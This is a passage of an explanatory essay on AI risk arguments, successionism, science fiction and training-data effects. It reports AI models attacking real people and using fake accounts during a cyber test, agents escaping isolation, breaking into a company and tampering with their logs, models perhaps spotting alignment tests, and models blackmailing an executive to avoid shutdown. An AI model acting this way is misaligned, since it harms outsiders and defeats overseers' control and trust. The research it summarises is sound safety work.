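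The bargain would be hard to keep once one side is much stronger. In *AI 2040*, a later scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, people willingly hand power to trustworthy AIs, according to the philosopher Torres, who criticizes the plan. Humans would survive and might do very well, but as in Iain M. Banks's Culture, they couldn't take the power back. Torres argues that the plan's supporters haven't considered how the handover would unfold among billions of people who don't want it, and that it might start a war. Whether a comfortable life under AI rule would be a good one depends on how much self-government matters, and learning more about machine consciousness wouldn't settle that.

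### Merging with the machines

Sam Altman described another way for humans to avoid being replaced in a 2017 essay, "The Merge". He guessed that humans would either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to merge with it. Elon Musk makes a similar case for his brain-implant company, Neuralink. He told a court that its aim was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

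One problem with merging humans and machines is that the human half may soon contribute very little. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments, and for some years after such events began, the teams could beat computers playing alone. Today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. A person merged with a superintelligence might likewise have little influence over what the combined mind does. If the machine half isn't conscious, the merger could slowly shrink the only part that has experiences, and if it is conscious, we would need to know whose experiences the combined mind is having.

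Vinge hoped for something more thorough, "that humans themselves would become their own successors". He thought minds that grew out of ours would remember their roots, which might temper any injustice. Unaltered people could expect kind treatment, perhaps even the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". As in Bernal's zoo, the people left behind would be mistaken about their own position, though Vinge's version sounds more pleasant. His hope also depends on a person being able to survive so great a change, and he doubted that the new era would fit our ideas of good and evil at all.

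Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that wanting transformed humans to take over is hardly better than wanting machines to, because biological humanity may disappear either way. An answer by the investor Peter Thiel illustrates why the two positions are hard to distinguish. When a New York Times columnist asked him in 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for some time before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies (quoted in Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*). Still, people who choose to be transformed have consented, unlike bystanders whom machines replace.

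### How many people want this?

Torres writes that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings. No poll has shown that, but American surveys offer some support. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* found that 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans in the summer of 2025. Another 25% were not concerned at all, though they may think it won't happen. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for such limits, but Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* also found that Americans prefer humans to make consequential decisions, even though 72% have used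 a major AI tool.

In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them" (Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*).

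Nobody seems to have polled AI researchers on succession itself, so the evidence about their views is mostly anecdotal. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that many people there see ceding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. But the AI developer she quoted said it wasn't his preferred outcome, only much better than everyone dying. A survey that didn't separate this kind of resignation from support would make successionism look more popular than it is.

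In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggested why successionism, the belief that machines should succeed humanity, might spread among people who build AI. He argued that they feel a strain between doing the work and knowing that it could end badly for everyone, so they are drawn to stories in which they are heroes and the future is good. Successionism is one such story, although he thought most of them settle for milder ones, such as the idea that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first. His argument might explain why people find these views attractive, but it doesn't show that any of them is false.

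## Does the case for AI risk depend on science fiction?

The technical argument that advanced AI is dangerous doesn't rely on any story, although Turing and Good both mentioned fiction when they made early versions of it. It usually runs like this:

1. People can build AI systems that are more capable than humans.
2. A system's intelligence doesn't fix its goals. This is the *orthogonality thesis*.
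3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to keep running and to gain resources. This is *instrumental convergence*.
4. Training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
5. Therefore there is a serious risk that people will lose control of such systems.

All four premises have serious critics, and most of the criticism has nothing to do with films.

### Can people build machines more capable than themselves?

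The usual argument that machines could surpass human intelligence is that the brain is a physical system that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, so it would be surprising if nothing better were possible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that the brain is too complex for anyone to describe in equations, so no computer can emulate it. But a machine may not have to emulate a brain to outperform one, just as chess programs beat every human player without thinking as people do.

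Other critics object that the goal is too vague. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) wrote in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) lacks both a clear definition and technical feasibility. The definition is still disputed, but the argument for AI risk doesn't need one. It requires only a system that can out-plan the people who try to correct it, even if it does other things badly. Feasibility is harder to deny than it was in 2022, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though this doesn't show that they would be good at getting and keeping power.

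Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long called language models a dead end. He disputes how and when machines will become more intelligent than people, but he accepts the premise that they eventually will.

### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". He defined intelligence as skill at finding means to an end and argued that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand that people want to live and still treat them as an obstacle or as raw material.

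Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant may disagree with Bostrom's thesis, because Kant thought that a fully rational being would recognise moral duties. If he was right, a superintelligence might work out how it ought to behave. The thesis fits better with David Hume's view that no one can work out what to want by reason alone. Even if there are moral truths for a machine to discover, it might know them and not care, as some people do.

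In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection, that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us in general relies on a broad sense that includes the ability to think about one's goals and revise them, but the claim that a superintelligence might make paperclips for ever relies on a narrow sense that covers only the choice of means. A machine that is intelligent in the broad sense might realise that making paperclips is pointless.

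One reply is that a machine would have to judge its goals by some standard, and the only standard it starts with is the goals it already has. The argument also requires only the narrow sense of intelligence. A machine that plans, persuades and writes software much better than people would be hard to stop even if it never reflected on what is worth doing.

The orthogonality thesis is a modest claim about what is possible. It implies that a superintelligence could be kind or ruthless, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will be good. But the thesis doesn't predict which goals real machines will have.

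### Why would a machine resist being switched off?

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, keeps its present goals and gets more money, energy and computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though it has no fear of death and no goal except delivering the coffee.

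LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this fear in a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They wrote that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines have not evolved. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a computer to develop a survival instinct, but it doesn't address Russell's example, in which the robot has no such instinct.

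In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues proved a mathematical version of the claim, and a toy example gives the idea. Suppose that shutting a machine down leads to one outcome, while leaving it on allows it to reach any one of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, shutdown comes top only one time in ten:

share of goals that favour staying on = 9/10

With 99 other outcomes the share rises to 99%. Most goals favour staying on simply because a running machine has more options.

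But developers don't choose goals at random, and the theorem is about machines that pursue their goals perfectly. Turner himself later warned against treating it as a prediction about the systems companies train. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they tend to keep their options open, but that this tendency is too weak to make catastrophe the default.

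Instrumental convergence is most worrying for a system that has an ambitious, long-term goal and a good chance of successfully resisting human control. A robot that resists its owner just to fetch a cup of coffee risks being dismantled, so its best plan is usually to obey.

### Does training produce the goals that developers want?

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. This can go wrong in at least two ways.

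The score used to train an AI may not capture what its developers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets while crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

Even if the score measures the right thing, the system may learn the wrong lesson from it. In a 2022 study led by Lauro Langosco, a program learned to play a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced identical behaviour, so no score could have distinguished between them.

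The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think such examples are too gloomy. "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023) argues that developers have more influence over a model than any parent has over a child, because they can read and change every number inside it and reward or penalise any behaviour they see. It adds that models pick up human values early because they learn from human writing. Belrose and Pope later objected to arguments that count possible goals, as the toy example above does. They argued that even if there are far more bad goals than good ones, that is no evidence that training finds a bad one.

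Much of the political disagreement about AI also depends on this premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) divides expert opinion into three camps. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence soon and think that whoever builds it first will control it and could then overpower every rival. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" mostly agree about the speed and the power, but expect the builders to lose control. A government that accepts the first view has a reason to race to build superintelligence, but on the second view everybody would lose that race. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human tasks without transforming the world so completely.

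### How the premises combine

The conclusion is about risk, so nobody has to be certain of the premises. Joseph Carlsmith broke a similar argument into six steps in 2021 and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
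| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader who thinks alignment will be much easier than he did, and halves the 40% in the third row, gets about 2.6%, still far higher than the risk most people would accept from a new power station. Someone who thinks any one step is close to impossible gets an estimate near zero. All six figures are personal judgements, and multiplying a long list of them can produce too low an estimate, as it did when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance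 of winning the 2016 Republican nomination.

### The intelligence explosion in numbers

The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but one would leave people much less time to notice and correct a mistake. An explosion depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner. The table shows the month in which each of the first five doublings of AI capability would be complete if the first took 12 months.

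| Each doubling takes | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 | 23.25 |
| As long as the last | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| 50% longer than the last | 12 | 30 | 57 | 97.5 | 158.25 |

If each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential, which is fast but never becomes infinite in a finite time. If each doubling takes longer than the last, capability keeps rising but ever more slowly, and the fifth doubling isn't complete until the fourteenth year.

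The time doesn't have to halve for this to happen. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time the last one took, and q is less than 1, the total is

12 + 12q + 12q² + … = 12 / (1 − q)

This gives 24 months when q is 0.5 and 120 months when q is 0.9. Physical limits would end the process before then.

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers study the efficiency of AI software, which is easier to measure. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss a number r, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also supplies more researchers. If r is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research workforce. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a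 steady rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other obstacles, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 18 months, and a year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind these estimates are thin.

The most disputed obstacle is computing power. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and extra researchers may be of little use without it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out two conditions for an explosion: thinking must substitute well enough for computing power, and AI must improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion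 to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments sometimes predict large results well, and better research might make them predict more.

Other things could also slow progress. A training run can take three months or more, however capable the system that designed it. Some tasks may be hard to automate. The supply of internet text will soon grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can also learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do in biology.

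### AI research by AI in 2026

AI already speeds up AI research, though nobody has shown that it has set off an intelligence explosion. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. It also estimated that in March 2026 AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August the share had reached 26%. Chan and colleagues cite both figures and judge that the gains are still too small to start an intelligence explosion, but are probably getting close to the level that would.

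In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its staff's use of AI agents.

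Later figures from the company show that these agents perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If the tasks they fail hold up the rest of the work, overall progress will speed up much less than the average suggests. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence of acceleration, but the estimate is very uncertain.

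Most of these measurements come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to impress investors and to play down a loss of control. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports that outsiders can check. Their paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto.

### What the films add

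The case for AI risk doesn't depend on any of the familiar images from science fiction, although the public's picture of that risk comes much more from *The Terminator* than from Steve Omohundro's work.

| Film image | Does the argument need it? | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | No | Indifference is enough, as with the paperclip machine |
| Awakening consciousness | No | The system can plan, whether or not it has experiences |
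| Robot bodies | No | Software can act through the internet, and through people it pays or deceives |
| A single rebel machine | No | The danger could come from one system, many copies or a gradual handover |
| Human victory | No | A system much more capable than people would probably win |

Science fiction's robot bodies are a particularly poor guide to real AI. Müller (2020) pointed out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can be entirely software, and that only a tiny proportion of robots are human-shaped "like in the movies". Humans win in films because films usually need a hero who can win.

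The image of a single rebel is misleading in a different way. Amadori and colleagues describe one route to disaster in which a superintelligence cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. In another, people hand over more and more economic, political and social roles to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take them back. This would involve no rebellion, and perhaps nobody would notice it happening. It resembles the gradual dependence on machines that Samuel Butler described.

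Some fiction does share the argument's premises. John Campbell's machines design better machines. Lem's Golem is much more intelligent than the generals who commissioned it and has no interest in their war, so its intelligence didn't give it the goals they hoped for. HAL's fear of disconnection is closer to instinct than to Russell's reasoning, but the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" protect themselves for an instrumental reason, because they expect humanity to suffer without them. Williamson's humanoids fit the argument best. They follow a badly worded directive without malice, and humans fail to stop them.

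These stories show that the premises are easy to understand, not that they are true.

### Is AI risk a transhumanist ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this charge in a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle". TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

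Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and ideas, and that the ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics. They think the movements together drive the race to build AGI. They see people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction as part of the same movement, since both treat a godlike machine as the most important thing in history. Meanwhile, they argue, the industry exploits low-paid workers, takes artists' work and concentrates power, and these harms get too little attention.

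Much of the history is right. Julian Huxley supported eugenics, the extropians' mailing list brought together several people who later shaped the field of AI safety, and Yudkowsky's institute helped DeepMind's founders find an investor. But in 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, objected that the label lumps together people, including socialists and libertarians, who disagree about almost everything. Some people in the supposed bundle want to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and others want governments to ban it.

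The worry about control also has sources outside the bundle. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if people use a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Hinton and Bengio spent decades in mainstream AI research before they began to warn about losing control of AI. The field has since become mixed. For example, Hinton and Bengio appear on the paper by Chan and colleagues alongside Hilary Greaves, a leading longtermist philosopher, and a researcher from Forethought, which has close links to effective altruism.

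Tracing where the argument came from, however accurately, wouldn't settle whether it is sound. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic bombs, in 1932. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which turned out to work. Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, but doctors still use his methods to test drugs because they are reliable. A critic who wants to show that instrumental convergence is false has to find the mistake in it.

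Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers normally test a product against a defined purpose, and a system meant to do everything for everyone has no such purpose, so nobody can test it properly. They recommend building narrower systems instead. Their argument is close to the fourth premise. They and many of the people they criticise agree that nobody knows how to make a fully general AI system safe, but the two groups draw different lessons from this.

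### Imagined futures and the money behind them

Scholars of science and technology make the subtler charge that shared visions of the future influence which projects governments and investors pay for, whether or not anyone has checked those visions. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions adopt and expect science to bring about, such as a nation made modern by nuclear power.

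Belsunces Gonçalves applies a related idea to AGI, which he calls a "sociotechnical fiction". Unlike a novel or film, it comes from inside science and technology, so people don't recognise it as fiction. He argues that AGI also generates *deep hype*. Ordinary hype is about a product expected soon and collapses if the product is late, but promises to transform civilisation are set so far in the future that nobody can show they have failed. Venture capitalists benefit because vague promises attract many kinds of investor. They can also present themselves as guardians of humanity's future, and regulation as an obstacle to it.

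This helps to explain why a technology that didn't exist could attract so much money, but it is weaker as a criticism of the risk argument. Belsunces Gonçalves analysed statements and documents from leading figures in AGI, which can show how a claim serves the people who make it but not whether it is true. Some of the promises also now have deadlines, such as OpenAI's goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI will judge its own results, but outsiders will be able to see if the March 2028 deadline passes without one.

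### What an idea's origin can still distort

People who share a background tend to imagine the same futures. For years, writers on AI risk paid most attention to a single superintelligence that takes over suddenly, and much less to a gradual loss of control or to a small group of people using obedient AI to seize power. The sudden takeover may be the most dangerous of these scenarios, but it is also the most dramatic and the one readers of Vinge already had in mind.

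Where people's beliefs come from also affects how much we can learn from counting supporters. If people join a field because they already believe its main conclusion, a survey showing that most of them believe it is weak evidence that it is true. The same applies to the field's critics, who may have chosen their own field because they distrust technology companies. It is better to assess each side's reasons than to count the people who agree with it.

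The way people first picture AI can make some remedies seem more natural than others. Someone who imagines an all-powerful machine may conclude that the right people must build it first, a view that suits companies that want to build it. Liability law, inspections and product recalls may come to mind more readily for someone who imagines faulty software.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a view of this second kind in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may change the world enormously, but over decades, and that people will stay in control.

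Some researchers distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and learning to use those products, which takes much longer. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to move slowly with AI, since mistakes there can be fatal.

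Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system can be very capable without having access to a bank account or a power grid. They consider the paperclip story unrealistic because it assumes that people would give great power to a machine that hadn't first proved reliable in less important jobs. They also think safety doesn't depend only on a machine's goals. Companies use audits, restricted access and alarms to protect themselves from dishonest employees, and similar measures should work on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient, and oppose drastic steps such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies.

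This is probably the best-developed alternative to the risk argument, and it is compatible with rapid improvement in AI. Its weakest assumption in 2026 is that adoption is slow everywhere. At Anthropic, the share of code written by AI rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in 16 months. AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would start, face few of the constraints that slow adoption in hospitals, because they work with software, can check many results automatically and gain an advantage from every week they save.

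A machine's good record in minor jobs is reassuring only if it behaves the same way when more is at stake. In films, the worry takes the form of a computer that pretends to be loyal until it strikes. A less dramatic version is that a system may have learned to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

### A warning that uses a story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the most extreme version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI models rather than design them, so nobody knows what a model will end up wanting. Evolution "trained" humans to spread their genes, and humans then invented contraception. A superintelligence would likewise want strange things its makers never intended, and people would die because it had other uses for the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares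 call for an international ban.

Their title claims much more than a serious risk. To support that claim, they have to treat training as almost certain to fail. Belrose and Pope would say that training is poorly compared to evolution, since evolution involved no inspection of brains or correction of behaviour.

The middle of the book is a story in which an invented company, Galvanic, sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable realizes that its makers will change it, escapes, makes money, recruits human helpers and eventually destroys humanity. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2007 that people shouldn't reason from fiction. His complaint about vivid detail also applies to the whole story.

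He and Soares offer the story as an illustration and say that real events would unfold differently. It answers readers who can't see how a program without a body could hurt anyone reasonably well, but it isn't evidence that such harm is likely.

### What AI systems have actually done

The case for AI risk now has some evidence from real machines, though until recently critics could fairly say it was about imaginary ones. Some of this evidence comes from staged tests, including tests in which models resorted to blackmail, perhaps in imitation of stories. An incident in July 2026 is harder to attribute to staging because the targets were real.

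The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could complete a hacking exercise, and had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in 10 of which a model took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine such runs, out of 43, involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

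During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the situation in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked in every sample when they let it carry on with the task. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

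The model's reasons were often poor, and the poor ones all favored the same side. For example, it concluded that the project's owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the likely motive was to finish the task. They admitted that their evidence for this was indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

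In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 32% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model also wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did.

This is useful evidence for two of the premises. Anthropic had tried to train Mythos 5 not to harm people, and the training worked when someone asked it a question but not when it was working on a long, difficult task. It also used deception and sought access it didn't have, without malice, to reach a goal that people had given it, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. But nobody found signs that it had the goal of surviving or gaining power for later use, and all the experiments involved hacking exercises, so they may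 not be strong evidence about AI models in other kinds of work.

The behaviour has appeared in more than one model and more than one test. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents were supposed to be working on security exercises in isolation. The agents instead set up a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

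Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that both cases call for better security. AISI agrees, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Newer Anthropic models also did far better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. However, they raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising a test.

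## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have shown that text about AI can change how an AI model behaves. It is much less certain that science fiction has made any real model behave worse, because nobody seems to have trained two models that differ only in how much science fiction was in their training data.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

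A language model begins as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During *pretraining*, a program adjusts these parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't yet act as an assistant, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

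*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it on example conversations and then reward the kinds of answer they prefer. Some add a stage before post-training, called *midtraining*, that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents.

Pretraining text has millions of authors, and a model can predict it better by inferring what sort of person is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) describes the hypothesis that models therefore learn to imitate many characters, or personas, and that post-training builds the assistant from pieces of them. Some of those pieces could come from fictional computers. If a text begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model will probably continue it by drawing on what people have written about AIs, including stories about HAL and Skynet.

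A plain description can have the same effect. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

In March 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), suggested that warnings about AI might help produce the behaviour they describe. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, he argued that a model trained to predict an article about AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. This hypothesis, called *self-fulfilling misalignment*, covers research papers and blog posts as well as fiction.

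Turner cited an earlier attempt to trace a model's output back to its training text. The model had written that it would prefer to stay switched on, and the document that most influenced this answer was a script about HAL 9000. But a commenter on Turner's post pointed out that the second most influential passage had no AI in it and described a man dying of thirst who feebly tries to wave away a snake. A model can evidently also learn about self-preservation from stories about people who want to live.

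A clearer case comes from Anthropic, where an early version of Claude 4 sometimes played the part of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own research papers. It mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company the researchers had invented for their experiment. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour, according to Transformer. The model had picked up its role from text about AI, in this case safety research rather than a novel.

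### Training models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They compared small models that had each been through pretraining from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. The main difference between the models was what that text contained about AI:

- The ordinary model trained on web text as it comes.
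- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents about AI or about menacing non-human minds such as HAL, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text.
- A third model trained on the ordinary text plus documents about AIs that misbehave, which added about 1%.
- A fourth trained on the ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents about AIs that behave well.

Other AI models wrote the extra documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

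The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety texts such as *AI 2027*. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. They generated none for the remaining 1,503, to see whether the lessons carried over to them.

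| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures in the last column come from a version of the test in which the model was told it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

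The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training. The evidence that misaligned examples do harm is weaker. Random answers would score 50%, so the ordinary model was already close to chance, and the misaligned examples changed its score only slightly, and not at all on the held-out questions.

After post-training, the model with extra misaligned examples chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did, by 21% to 34%, which suggests that bad examples don't simply teach bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may give a model a clearer idea of it, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Timing also seems to matter. When they added misaligned documents only near the end of the base model's training, misaligned choices rose to between 67% and 74%, and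 were still at 42% to 43% after post-training. Bad examples can therefore do lasting harm, but a novel that had been on the internet for years would normally appear throughout the training text, not just near the end.

The study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fiction. The filter removed news reports, safety papers and ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about killer robots. The added documents were also a mix of types, and they closely resembled many of the test questions.

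In an appendix, the researchers describe a more direct test of hopeful fiction. They gave one model public-domain novels that an AI had rewritten to include a kindly artificial companion, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI friend. They gave another model stories about a virtuous artificial being facing various conflicts. Both sets did much worse than the documents written to match the test. The researchers suggested that much of a story is scenery and plot, and that a small model may not be able to apply a story about a pleasant journey down the Mississippi to a decision about deceiving its developers.

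The study has other limits. Its models were far less capable than commercial ones and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. The researchers could afford just one training run for each version. The models' post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily.

### A larger test at OpenAI

Two months later, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a much stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini, on some of the same documents. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, but received no safety training.

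On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In most tests that resembled real conversations, it made little difference whether the extra documents showed good or bad behaviour, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. Blackmail was an exception, with the version given examples of good behaviour doing best. On tasks the models had to carry out, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, all three had about the same average scores.

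OpenAI suggested that training on text about misconduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster later. This explanation would fit the awkward result in the smaller study. It would also mean that a story about a treacherous computer can be useful training material, at least if the right post-training follows.

### The blackmail tests

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI model handled email for a fictional organisation. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle was about to have the model wiped and was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown.

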